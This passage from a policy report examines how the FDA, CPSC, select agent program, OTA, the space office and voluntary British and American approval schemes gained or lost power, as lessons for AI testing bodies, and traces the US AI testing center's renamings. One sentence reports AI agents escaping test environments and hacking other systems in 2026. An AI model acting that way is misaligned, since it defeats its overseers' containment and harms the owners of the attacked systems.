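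The renamings of the US center show how much can depend on the coder's judgment. A new name alone does not count as the end of an agency under either rule. Carpenter and Lewis also required a change of functions, personnel and organization, so a coder who thought the center had kept its core mission would record one continuous agency, while a coder who disagreed might record that one agency ended in 2025 and another began the same day.

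The center might not have been in the data, because Lewis excluded research institutions and offices too small to appear in the government's official manual. The coding also did not record whether an agency gained new powers or whether legislators later used its work. If an office spent fifty years testing products with their makers' consent and never influenced a law, it would still count among the most successful agencies in the sample.

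## Small agencies before and after a crisis

Case histories can show whether an agency that survived also gained power. Two small American offices, the federal drug regulator and a program that controls dangerous germs, gained much stronger powers after disasters. The Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding without any disaster. Congress has kept the commercial space office from issuing most passenger-safety rules, even after a fatal crash. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has gained and lost power several times.

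### Two drug disasters

The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry act against adulterated and mislabeled products already on sale, but did not let it review drugs before they were sold. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (Junod, 2018) reports that the bureau's head, Harvey Wiley, expected his chemists to find violations and explain them to the offenders, who would then change their practices. He saw little need for lawyers or inspectors.

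Many companies were less cooperative. The bureau and its successor, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), spent the next decades in court and learned what the law did not cover. The seller of a laxative called Crazy Water Crystals lost at least 13 times, then moved his claims from the label to the radio. The FDA had no authority over advertising, so he could keep telling listeners that the crystals cured high blood pressure.

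In early 1933 the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, visited a new assistant secretary of agriculture to explain a routine letter about pesticide residues, and left with permission to draft a replacement for the 1906 Act. The agency hired Ruth Lamb, a former advertising copywriter, to publicize the law's gaps. It also assembled an exhibit of harmful but legal products, which a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors". Lamb's book of that name helped win over women's groups, which became important allies. Even so, the FDA's history describes the bill as "languishing in Congress for five years".

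In September 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a drug that doctors had used safely as a tablet and powder. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and the law did not require toxicity tests (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The American Medical Association's laboratory identified the poison, and the FDA learned of the deaths from a New York physician. The agency sent out nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists, who recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. By Junod's count, the rest killed 107 people, many of them children.

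The FDA could seize the drug only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal basis for acting. Campbell publicly called this a "technical and trivial charge" and asked Congress to require that all medicines be safe when used as directed.

Congress passed the new law in June 1938. It required manufacturers to submit an application showing that a new drug was safe before selling it, and it gave the FDA authority over cosmetics and medical devices. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes how the FDA changed from a policing agency that confiscated bad drugs to one that oversaw the evaluation of new ones. Much of the statute came from the agency's five years of work on its draft, but legislators added the most important power, the new-drug requirement,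 in response to the deaths.

That power mattered when an American company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Under the 1938 Act, an application took effect automatically after a fixed period unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the agency's reviewer, found the safety evidence incomplete and kept asking for more. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports an estimated 17 affected births in the United States, where doctors had handed out samples and some mothers had obtained the drug abroad, compared with more than 10,000 in 46 countries. The Cato Institute calls Kelsey's heroism a myth because, it argues, she was simply waiting for information from the company. That may be true, but before 1938 the company could have sold the drug without waiting for her review.

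Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices for more than two years when the thalidomide story reached the American public in July 1962. He reintroduced his bill with provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent a similar disaster. Congress dropped his price controls and passed the rest unanimously that October. Manufacturers now also had to prove that a drug worked, and the FDA had to approve it before they could sell it.

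### Dangerous germs

In 1995 a microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria after misrepresenting why he wanted them. He was convicted of mail and wire fraud. As with the elixir, officials had to rely on a charge that had little to do with the danger, because such germs were quite easy to obtain legally. Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to list dangerous germs and toxins ("select agents") and register laboratories that transferred them, according to a short history by the Federal Select Agent Program. The department gave the work to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

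The program had a large gap. CDC's *The Select Agent Rule* (2002) explains that the program covered transfers of 38 agents and that laboratories had to register only if they planned to send one to another laboratory. A laboratory that stored anthrax but never shipped any did not have to register.

In autumn 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax, which killed five people. Within weeks Congress made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification. A further law in June 2002 gave everyone who held a select agent until 10 September to notify the government, as *NEW SELECT AGENT DOCUMENTS* records. The law also ordered rules on the possession and use of select agents, as well as their transfer. Those rules took effect in February 2003. CDC now shared the program with the Agriculture Department.

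In a later history, the Federal Select Agent Program (2023) calls the 1996 version the "foundation for today's program". That seems a fair description of the structure, since Congress kept the list and registration system and extended them to more laboratories. But there is little public evidence that CDC staff drafted or campaigned for the 2002 law, so this case is weaker support than the FDA's for the idea that officials turn a crisis into new powers.

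The new rules also did more to close the gap in the register than to address how the attack had happened. The FBI later concluded that the letters came from a scientist at an Army laboratory who worked with anthrax as part of his job. A register of everyone who held anthrax would have included that laboratory, though the background checks Congress added in 2002 might have been more relevant.

### An office with a statute and no money

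A 1972 law created the Office of Technology Assessment to give Congress independent advice on science and technology. The office had no power over companies. It wrote long reports, mostly for congressional committees, under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. By the mid-1990s it had fewer than 200 staff and cost about $22 million a year.

The November 1994 election led to the office's closure in September 1995. Republicans won both houses of Congress and promised to cut government spending, including Congress's own. The office was an easy target because Congress could close it with only a line in a spending bill. It had defenders in both parties, but its main readers were committee chairs and their staff, and the chairs had just changed.

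Congress never repealed the statute that created the office, so a later Congress could have revived it just by funding it. Supporters tried several times without success, and the Government Accountability Office took on some of the work. The analysts had long since found other jobs, so keeping the statute did not preserve their expertise. Under the bills to codify the US AI testing center, Congress could still defund the center in the same way.

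### The commercial space office

The Federal Aviation Administration's commercial space office licenses private rocket launches and can refuse a license to protect people on the ground. In 2004, as companies began to plan flights for paying passengers, Congress barred the office from regulating how they designed or operated spacecraft for the safety of those on board. The main exception let the office restrict a feature or practice that had already caused a death, a serious injury or a near miss. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent. Supporters called this a learning period and argued that early rules would fix designs in place before anyone knew which were safest.

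The office's staff used the time to write recommended practices for protecting people on board, which they published in August 2014. Their head, George Nield, had argued earlier that year for letting the ban expire in 2015, as the law then provided. On 31 October 2014 SpaceShipTwo, a craft built for Virgin Galactic, broke up on a test flight over California, killing the co-pilot and badly injuring the pilot. Accident investigators found that the co-pilot had unlocked the craft's braking system too early and that the builder had not guarded against such a mistake. They also criticized the office's review of the flight, partly because pressure to decide quickly had made it less thorough.

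A year later Congress extended the ban to 2023, and in 2024 extended it again to January 2028. The office had a statute, experienced staff and written guidance, but its authority over passenger safety did not grow even after a fatal accident. No new legislation was needed to change this, because the ban would have lapsed if Congress had done nothing.

It probably mattered that the victim was a professional test pilot rather than a paying passenger. Supporters of the ban could present the crash as the kind of hard lesson that a learning period was meant to allow. The small industry also had a clear interest in keeping the ban, and there were hardly any passengers yet to oppose it.

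### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began with far more power than any of today's testing institutes. A temporary national commission studied product safety for three years and reported to Congress in 1970. The 1972 law that followed let the CPSC set mandatory standards, ban products, order recalls and inspect factories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, the law also protected the five commissioners by giving them seven-year terms, limiting any one party to three seats, and allowing the president to remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance.

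In 1981, without a disaster to prompt it, Congress told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to rely on voluntary industry standards unless they would reduce a risk too little or companies were unlikely to follow them. Congress also added steps to the agency's rulemaking process. By 2018 the agency had issued about 40 mandatory rules and bans, most of them before the 1981 changes. Business complaints led to deep staff cuts under President Reagan, and Claims Journal (2007) reported that the full-time staff had fallen to about 400, less than half the 1980 level. One commissioner said many employees were looking for other work because they doubted that the agency would survive in any meaningful form.

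Then, in 2007, companies recalled millions of products, many of them toys made in China. The acting chairman, Nancy Nord, had already sent Congress a list of proposed powers. In testimony that November, Nord (2007) thanked a House committee for involving the agency's staff in writing its bill and for adopting several of her proposals. One would let the CPSC, instead of the company, decide whether buyers of a recalled product got a refund, a repair or a replacement. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* confirms that the final law included this change.

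Nord also opposed a stronger bill in the Senate. ABC News' *Head of Consumer Safety Opposes Plan to Expand Agency* (2007) reported that the bill would more than double the agency's funding over seven years and raise some fines to as much as $100 million. She argued that such large fines would lead worried companies to swamp the agency with trivial reports, but she denied ever saying that the agency needed no more resources. Her fellow commissioner Thomas Moore asked Congress for more money, staff and authority, so the commissioners did not share a single position in 2007.

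The final act passed by 424 votes to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate. It made several voluntary standards mandatory, mainly for children's products, and allowed a faster procedure for those rules. It also created a public database and strengthened enforcement. The CPSC still had a general duty to defer to voluntary standards. Even so, both the law's drafters and the agency expected a turning point, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Commission*.

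The agency came under pressure again in 2025. In May, its Democratic commissioners voted to keep representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, from entering headquarters to fire staff. Bicycle Retailer's *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026) reports that emails sent later that day announced that the commissioners themselves had been fired. A judge reinstated them in June, but the Supreme Court blocked the reinstatement in July.

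In August the remaining leadership withdrew four proposed rules, saying in a press release that they failed to advance safety. One was a rule for table saws that the CPSC had projected would prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year. The administration also proposed moving the agency's work into the health department, which would require legislation, and cutting its staff from 534 to 459. A letter from the National Consumers League (2026) notes that 139 organizations and individuals asked Congress to refuse.

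Congress has so far given the CPSC some protection from budget cuts. The administration asked for $135 million two years running, but Product Safety Letter reported that enacted funding stayed at nearly $151 million. In October 2026 the CPSC announced that its inspector general had credited the new leadership with progress on old management problems. Former staff, however, told Consumer Reports that they feared the agency was weaker than ever.

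### What the Supreme Court changed

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Court read the Constitution as giving executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The Court said executive power includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing companies in federal court. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect such commissioners from removal.

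The ruling directly covered only the Federal Trade Commission, but in September a federal appeals court applied *Slaughter* to the CPSC and upheld the dismissals. On the same day as the ruling, the Supreme Court upheld protections for Federal Reserve governors, citing the Fed's distinct history. The Court did not settle whether the president can personally remove lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint.

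For a federal AI body, this makes it harder to combine power with independence. If Congress let the US testing center block a model's release, the center's leaders would exercise executive power over private companies, and the president could very likely dismiss them at will. Lewis found that agencies lasted longer when their leaders had fixed terms or had to come from both parties, but the finding comes from a period when courts enforced such protections. It may therefore overstate how much the same features would help a new regulator last.

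Congress could instead require a minimum number of members, or votes from more than a bare majority, before an agency acts. These rules would limit what a president's appointees could do alone, but they could also leave the agency unable to act. The CPSC regained a quorum only in September 2026, when a second new commissioner took office.

### Would the disaster have been enough?

One explanation of new regulation is that a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond, with agencies playing almost no part. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes this view as common among scholars and traces it back at least to Bernstein and Downs. If it is right, Congress would have passed much the same laws without any small agency to build on.

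Campbell's own statement about the elixir gives some reason to doubt that a disaster will always get a capable agency's draft bill passed. He listed other drugs that had recently killed or blinded people, including dinitrophenol, which was still doing so in 1937. The FDA already had a bill before Congress, but none of those injuries got it passed. They built up slowly, across many patients and doctors, while the elixir killed more than 100 people within weeks and had one manufacturer's name on the bottle.

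The content of the laws is better evidence that earlier work matters. Thalidomide was unsafe, but it worked well enough as a sedative, so a rule that drugs must be effective would have done little to stop it. Congress adopted such a rule in 1962 largely because it was already part of the debate over Kefauver's bill. The CPSC's power to choose the remedy in a recall is an even clearer example. The agency proposed it before Congress wrote the bill, and the final law included it.

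Other facts suggest that the disaster mattered more than the existing agency. Congress added the requirement to show that new drugs were safe to the 1938 bill only after the 1937 deaths, and the scientists who identified the poison worked for a private association. Congress also created the first select agent rules in 1996 without an existing program to build on. Having a draft ready did not always save time. The 1962 law passed about three months after the thalidomide story broke, but the 1938 Act passed roughly eight months after the deaths despite five years of preparation. The 2002 law on germs took about as long.

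The 2007 toy recalls count against the idea that agencies with more capacity are given more power. The CPSC had lost more than half its staff, and a sponsor of the Senate bill argued for rebuilding it because it was "completely overwhelmed." An agency's weakness can be an argument for giving it new powers when the public blames a failure on its lack of resources. It could also persuade legislators to give the work to someone else.

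Comparing countries' responses to the same disaster would help. Thalidomide did far more damage in Britain than in the United States, yet Britain first responded with a voluntary review scheme, while Congress strengthened its existing system of compulsory review. This fits the idea that governments extend the oversight they already have, although the two countries differed in many other ways.

These cases suggest that an existing agency affects what a law contains and who enforces it more than whether the law passes. That would still matter a good deal for AI, because a law written in a hurry after a disaster might require tests that measure the wrong thing, and people who had spent years testing AI systems could point this out.

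### Remembered successes

People cite the FDA in nearly every argument for building an agency early, but the example calls for caution. People know about the Bureau of Chemistry because it became the FDA. An office that tested products for six years, lost its budget and closed would leave few records, and few people would know about it.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a government founds 100 small offices and 30 of them close before any disaster strikes their field. Of the other 70, 20 go through a disaster, and 8 of those gain strong powers. Historians then write about 7 of the 8 successes but only 1 of the 12 offices that gained nothing. The apparent and actual rates of success would be

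- in the history books: 7 ÷ 8 ≈ 88%
- among offices that went through a disaster: 8 ÷ 20 = 40%
- among all the offices founded: 8 ÷ 100 = 8%

A legislator deciding whether to fund a new office needs something close to the last figure, but will mostly hear the first. Nobody knows the real numbers, because Lewis's data show whether agencies survived, but not what powers they had.

Accounts of disasters have a similar selection bias. Historians call an event a turning point because a law followed it, so the deaths from dinitrophenol are much less famous than those from the elixir. Counting only the events that changed the law makes it seem as if disasters reliably do so. Adding cases such as the space office and the Office of Technology Assessment reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because both are well known and the offices that would correct it most are those nobody has written about.

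Ballentine worked in the FDA's public affairs office and Junod was an FDA historian, so both may have had an interest in portraying the agency favorably. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of Carpenter's later book on the FDA, is hostile to the agency's power, yet it too describes officials who worked hard to exploit opportunities to expand their influence. Officials probably did push for new powers, since both admirers and opponents of the agency say so. That doesn't show that the pushing made the difference, and agency historians have little reason to doubt that it did.

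### What separates growth from loss

The table compares episodes instead of agencies, because the CPSC belongs in both groups.

| Episode | Outside support | Proposal ready beforehand | Visible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 1938 | Women's groups | Yes, from the agency | 107 deaths | Review of safety before sale |
| FDA, 1962 | Kefauver and allies | Yes, from the Senate | Birth defects, mostly abroad | Proof that drugs work |
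| Select agents, 2002 | Little evidence of any | Existing transfer rules | Five deaths | Rules on possession and use |
| CPSC, 1981 | Consumer groups | No | No sudden event | Duty to defer to industry standards |
| Technology Assessment, 1995 | Some members of Congress | No | None | No funding |
| CPSC, 2008 | Consumer groups | Yes, from the agency | Recalls of millions of products | Stronger enforcement |
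| Space office, 2015 | Little | Guidance, but no bill | One death | Longer ban on rules |
| CPSC, 2025 and 2026 | 139 signatories | No | No sudden event | Commissioners dismissed, proposed rules withdrawn |

All of these agencies had a statute, so having one does not distinguish the groups. The survival statistics suggest that a statute may help an agency last until a crisis, but it did not save the Office of Technology Assessment's budget or prevent the CPSC's losses. Outside support does not distinguish the groups well either, because the CPSC had it in both good and bad years, and the select agent program apparently grew without much of it.

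Visible harm comes closest to separating the gains from the losses. All four gains followed a sudden and widely reported danger, and three of the four losses or limits came without one. The exception is the space office, which suggests that it matters whether the people hurt had accepted the risk. Children who swallowed a medicine and people who opened their mail had not accepted any. Most of the gains also had a ready proposal, but with so few episodes we cannot separate its effect from that of the harm. Eight episodes from one country, chosen because their outcomes were already known, can suggest conditions but cannot test them.

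The comparison with AI is weakest on enforcement. By 1937 the FDA and its predecessor had spent three decades seizing products and taking companies to court, and so had learned where the law failed. When the elixir appeared, the agency had inspectors across the country and at least a technical legal basis for using them. The British and American testing bodies examine models by consent, so they can learn much more about what models do than about how a company behaves when a regulator tries to compel it. The select agent program was closer in age to the AI bodies, about four and a half years old when the anthrax letters arrived, but it too had binding rules and a register.

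The harm might also be harder to picture than a poisoned child, even when it is serious, as when AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems in 2026. After a larger AI disaster, people might argue for months over which model was involved and whether its developer, its user or a third party was at fault. A testing body might be able to establish what had happened, as the medical association's laboratory did in 1937. Its findings would be more persuasive if it had already warned the public about that kind of failure, as the FDA had with its exhibit of dangerous but legal products four years before the elixir.

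## Voluntary approval schemes in medicine and biology

The agencies in the last section all had a statute before their crises, but the British and American AI testing bodies started with only the companies' consent. Their closest precedents are schemes in which drug companies or scientists accepted outside review that no law required. Two British schemes, for new medicines and for embryo research, became compulsory after six to eight years. An American committee on genetic engineering lasted more than forty years without becoming a regulator.

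### The Dunlop Committee

When the harm done by thalidomide became known in 1962, a British company could sell a new drug without showing its safety data to anyone. A government subcommittee recommended an independent panel of experts to check a drug's toxicity tests before doctors tried it on patients, check the trial results before it went on general sale, and then collect reports of side effects. Two members dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not be enough. According to Hansard (1963), the official record of Parliament, the government replied that it was already reviewing drug law with a view to legislation, but that safety should not wait for that.

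The Committee on Safety of Drugs began work in January 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh physician. Its members were unpaid practicing doctors, with a small full-time staff of doctors and pharmacists. According to The Spectator's *Living with Drugs*, the committee's decisions had no legal force, but manufacturers had agreed to submit their new products and accept its verdicts, and they did. Their trade associations had promised that no member would test a new drug on patients, or market it, against the committee's advice.

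Much of the work was informal. Staff who found a gap in a company's data could ask the company about it, which avoided the delays of a fixed legal procedure. After a drug went on sale, doctors reported suspected side effects on yellow cards, a system that Britain still uses. The committee was also secretive. A minister explained in Hansard (1972) that it did not usually name the substances that companies submitted. Outsiders could not easily tell which drugs it had turned down or how often it had given in to companies, so the scheme's good reputation is based largely on the accounts of people who took part in it.

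Companies probably cooperated for several reasons. Thalidomide had frightened doctors, and a favorable review reassured them. The National Health Service paid for most prescriptions, so defying the committee would have meant defying their main customer's advisers. Ministers had also said publicly that a law was coming, and refusing to cooperate would probably have brought it sooner.

Kenneth Robinson, the Labour health minister from 1964, wanted that law. He had attacked the voluntary scheme when the previous government proposed it, according to The Spectator (1970). The committee also wanted a law. Its report for 1965 said that the lack of legal powers had not hampered it, but that its arrangements should have a permanent place in legislation. Robinson quoted this when he presented his bill in February 1968 (Hansard, *Medicines Bill*). He added that if Parliament had considered the bill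 four years earlier, without the committee's experience, "it would have been a less good Bill."

Parliament passed the Medicines Act that October, and licensing began in 1971, more than seven years after the committee started work. The Act kept the committee's two checkpoints and made them compulsory. *Orphans in the Market* explains that a company now needed a certificate before a clinical trial and a license before sale, and that reviewers had to consider a drug's efficacy as well as its safety. Robinson planned to merge the committee's staff with the licensing staff, so that companies would deal with people who knew the experts' views. Dunlop became the first chairman of the Medicines Commission, the new senior advisory body. Of the three schemes, this one gives the clearest evidence that procedures, criteria and people can pass from a voluntary body to a statutory one.

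In return, the industry got safeguards against unfair refusals. Ministers could not refuse a license because of a drug's price, and they had to consult experts before refusing one on safety grounds. A company facing refusal could put its case to an expert committee and then to the Medicines Commission. The minister presented these procedures as reassurance, whereas in Moe's theory they are a way for opponents to slow an agency down. The opposition spokesman, Maurice Macmillan, complained about inspectors' powers to enter premises and the minister's wide discretion, but he called the bill's aims admirable and said he would vote for it.

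The Act kept a weakness of the voluntary scheme. The committee had reviewed only new drugs, and the Act likewise left thousands of existing products on sale without review. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* points out that one of them was Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test. In 1975 the government set up a committee to assess older drugs, which finished its work in 1990.

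The voluntary scheme may also have delayed the law. The US Congress strengthened drug review within months of the thalidomide story, while Britain took about nine years to make review compulsory. In 1966 an MP asked Robinson when he would strengthen the committee's powers. He answered that legislation would come when parliamentary time permitted and that companies were meanwhile cooperating fully with the voluntary scheme (Hansard, 1966). His answer is fairly good evidence that a working scheme made the law less urgent, though the bill was long and complicated and might have taken years anyway.

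A voluntary scheme's success could even become an argument against having a law at all. The Spectator called the voluntary scheme "a roaring success" and its replacement "paperchasing humbug". Britain kept the Act, but Hartley and Maynard (1982) still discussed going back to voluntary approval in their study of what the Act cost. The Office of Health Economics, which the drug industry's trade association had founded, published the study.

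### Licensing embryo research

The second British scheme began with scientists who feared a ban. In 1984 a government inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a statutory authority to license in vitro fertilization (IVF) treatment and research on human embryos. Most members of Parliament who spoke on the report opposed all embryo research.

Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, traced the response through the archives of the Medical Research Council, a public funder of science. (Johnson had campaigned for the research.) After the first debate, a council official wrote a hurried memo about setting up voluntary licensing with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The official added that the health secretary, worried about pressure for a moratorium, was considering something similar. In February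 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have banned the creation and use of human embryos except to help a woman become pregnant. The council and the college founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority the next month. Powell's bill later ran out of parliamentary time.

A clinic or laboratory sent the authority an application with its research proposals. Members normally visited before deciding whether to grant a license, as AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority* records. Researchers had to explain why they could not get the same information from other species and show that their aim was relevant to a clinical problem such as infertility or genetic disease, according to *Species Choice and Model Use*. The scheme cost £82,000 in its first year, by the council's figures in Hansard (1986). A clinic that worked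 without a license broke no law, but it risked its professional standing and perhaps its research grants.

The authority gave scientists time. In April 1990, days before the decisive Commons vote, a London hospital announced the first pregnancies in which doctors had tested embryos to avoid passing on a genetic disease. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that the threat of a ban was a major reason why scientists pursued this technique. According to Hansard, the health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, warned in the debate that hostile amendments would make research within the authority's guidelines unlawful. MPs voted by 364 to 193 to let research continue. After five years of licensed work, Clarke could defend a specific, supervised activity, though the medical promise of embryo testing probably changed more votes than the licensing did.

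The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 replaced the authority with a statutory regulator. Powerbase's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* dates the new body from 1 August 1991. The voluntary period had lasted almost six and a half years. Breaking the new rules could lead to prison, with sentences of up to ten years for the worst offenses, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*.

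Licensing by application and a ban on keeping research embryos alive beyond 14 days both continued under the new regulator. The voluntary authority deserves only part of the credit, because Warnock's committee had proposed both before the authority existed. When the government introduced the bill, it named the committee's recommendations as the basis of the legislation (Hansard (1989)). The authority contributed by showing that licensing worked in practice. There is little evidence about whether its staff moved to the new regulator, and its budget cannot have paid for many.

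The scientists had reasons to support the law despite its prison sentences. Without a statute, any later Parliament could have revived Powell's bill, and the new law explicitly permitted research as well as limiting it. *The embryo as moral work object* describes the creation of the regulator as crucial to the Act's passage because it made research accountable to the public.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

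In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that this could create a dangerous new germ. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and sorted the rest by risk. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security. Riskier experiments required a higher level, and often a weakened strain of bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

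The guidelines were not law, but a university that broke them could lose its NIH funding, so in practice most academic scientists had to follow them. A private company without federal grants could ignore them.

Members of Congress tried to close that gap with more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy for a national commission with authority over companies as well as universities. Without waiting for Congress, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines binding in 1977 on everyone within its borders, including Harvard and MIT.

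Scientists lobbied hard against the federal bills, and new evidence helped them. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Other experiments suggested that bacteria sometimes exchange DNA in similar ways in nature. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn, and none of the bills passed.

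In 1980 NIH set up a procedure for companies to submit their plans voluntarily, with protection for trade secrets. Eli Lilly sought the committee's agreement before growing insulin-producing bacteria in volumes above the guidelines' ten-liter limit. Companies wanted to avoid new bills and a patchwork of local rules, and drugmakers would need the Food and Drug Administration's approval for their products anyway. NIH kept relaxing the guidelines as experiments went on without serious accidents. In 1986, after about six years of voluntary review, the White House gave authority over commercial biotechnology not to NIH but to the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Agriculture Department, under existing laws.

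The committee then turned to gene therapy and reviewed proposed trials in public. NIH took away its power to approve them in 1997, partly because the FDA was reviewing the same trials. Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial in Pennsylvania. NIH then discovered that researchers using the same type of virus had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to the agency. It tightened its procedures but did not restore the committee's approval power. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials, renamed the committee and gave it a broader advisory role.

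This counts as narrowing under the definition used here, but it is not obviously a failure. The FDA had binding authority over gene therapy throughout, so the main loss was a public forum for discussing trials. Congress may also have been right not to create a commission, if the original fears about recombinant bacteria were exaggerated.

### When consent became law

In both British cases someone in authority had proposed legislation before the voluntary scheme began. Ministers were reviewing drug law in 1963, and Warnock recommended a statutory authority in 1984. Supporters of a law could press the government to follow through. In October 1989 the Labour MP Harriet Harman asked whether the embryo authority would get a statutory basis, and the minister promised legislation "at the earliest opportunity" (Hansard (1989)). There was no similar expectation of legislation for the American committee,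 and NIH, whose job was to fund research, had little wish to police companies.

What the people under review expected to happen without a law also mattered. Embryo researchers feared a ban. Drug companies had already promised to obey the committee, so the Act changed less for them than it would have in 1963, and it gave them rights of appeal. American biologists expected a federal commission to be worse than the guidelines they already followed, and by late 1977 they had good reason to think they could avoid one.

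The American case also shows that expertise can weaken the argument for regulation, since better evidence about *E. coli* made a new law seem less necessary. An honest testing body may find that some dangers are smaller than people feared. If the legislature then decides not to act, it has still used the body's work.

Part of the difference may come from how the two legislatures work rather than from the schemes. A British government with a majority can usually pass its own bill once it finds the time, whereas the American bills had to get through several committees in two chambers. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations.

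### Where the comparison with AI fails

Britain had many drug companies in 1963, and a trade association could speak for most of them. If one company had left the scheme, the committee would still have seen nearly all new drugs. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models. This makes it easier for a government to negotiate with them, but each has far more bargaining power than a single drug company had. If one refused testing under a voluntary agreement, a large share of the most dangerous models could go untested by the government.

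Most of the developers whose models the UK institute tests are American, and they could launch in Britain late or not at all. They also have to consider their own government's wishes, as they did in September 2026. Many drug companies selling in Britain were also foreign, but they had to import a physical product and sell it largely to a public health service. IVF clinics could not easily move abroad. A British law could control sales of AI models in Britain, but it would do little about a model that a foreign developer had released for anyone to download. An American law would have more power over American companies.

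AI products also change much faster than drugs. A tablet that passed the Dunlop Committee contained the same molecule ten years later. Approval of an AI model goes out of date quickly, because the developer may replace the model within months or connect it to new tools that let it do more. The embryo law could rely on a limit of 14 days because embryos develop on much the same schedule every time, but AI development has no equally stable point at which to set a limit.

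The yellow cards may be the easiest part of these schemes to copy for AI, because reports of harm after release stay useful even when the product keeps changing. But they depended on doctors, who saw patients regularly and could recognize an unusual reaction, and few users of an AI system can do the same.

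## The record of the US testing center

The US center has had three names in three years, and each new name led people to ask whether its purpose had changed. Its assigned duties and published work changed less than its name did, and it tested models by consent throughout. The bigger changes were to who ran the center and what it could publish, and they came between April and August 2026, while its name stayed the same.

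| Name | Stated mission | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 | Reduce the risks of AI models, help people recognize synthetic content, work with allies | Joint tests with Britain before release, draft guidelines on misuse |
| CAISI, from June 2025 | Test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, set voluntary standards, oppose foreign regulation | Evaluations of Chinese models, draft guidance on testing methods |
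| CAISSI, from autumn 2026 | The same duties, with "SI" in place of "AI" | Practices for handling incidents, draft guidance on measuring misuse |

### From Biden's order to the first renaming

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described plans in March 2024 to reduce the risks of models and to work on watermarking synthetic content so that people can tell it from real content. The institute also talked to allied governments about giving companies similar conditions in different countries. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the institute on safety evaluations.

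President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The institute stayed open because the Commerce Department had itself decided to create it, but it no longer had a presidential policy behind it. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, the administration left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris that winter, and it narrowly escaped large cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency.

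The same Axios article, from May 2025, described a plan to rename the institute but keep the word "safety" in its name. One of the article's two unnamed sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities. The new name that Lutnick announced in June did not include "safety". He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute's guidelines had always been voluntary, so they had never legally restricted anyone.

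FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's main role as "more or less the same". That seems right about testing. The center kept the job of evaluating models, writing guidance, making voluntary agreements and serving as the industry's main contact in government. Watermarking was no longer among the duties either outlet listed, and the international role had nearly reversed. Kelly's institute had looked for common ground with other governments, while the new center was to argue against their regulations. This change in the international work comes closest to what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion.

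### The Action Plan and the turn to Chinese models

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center more tasks. One was to study frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of how far they repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers. Another was to help prepare for failures of AI systems. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST staff members, one of them from the center, quotes the plan's instruction that NIST work with industry to build AI into existing standards for responding to incidents.

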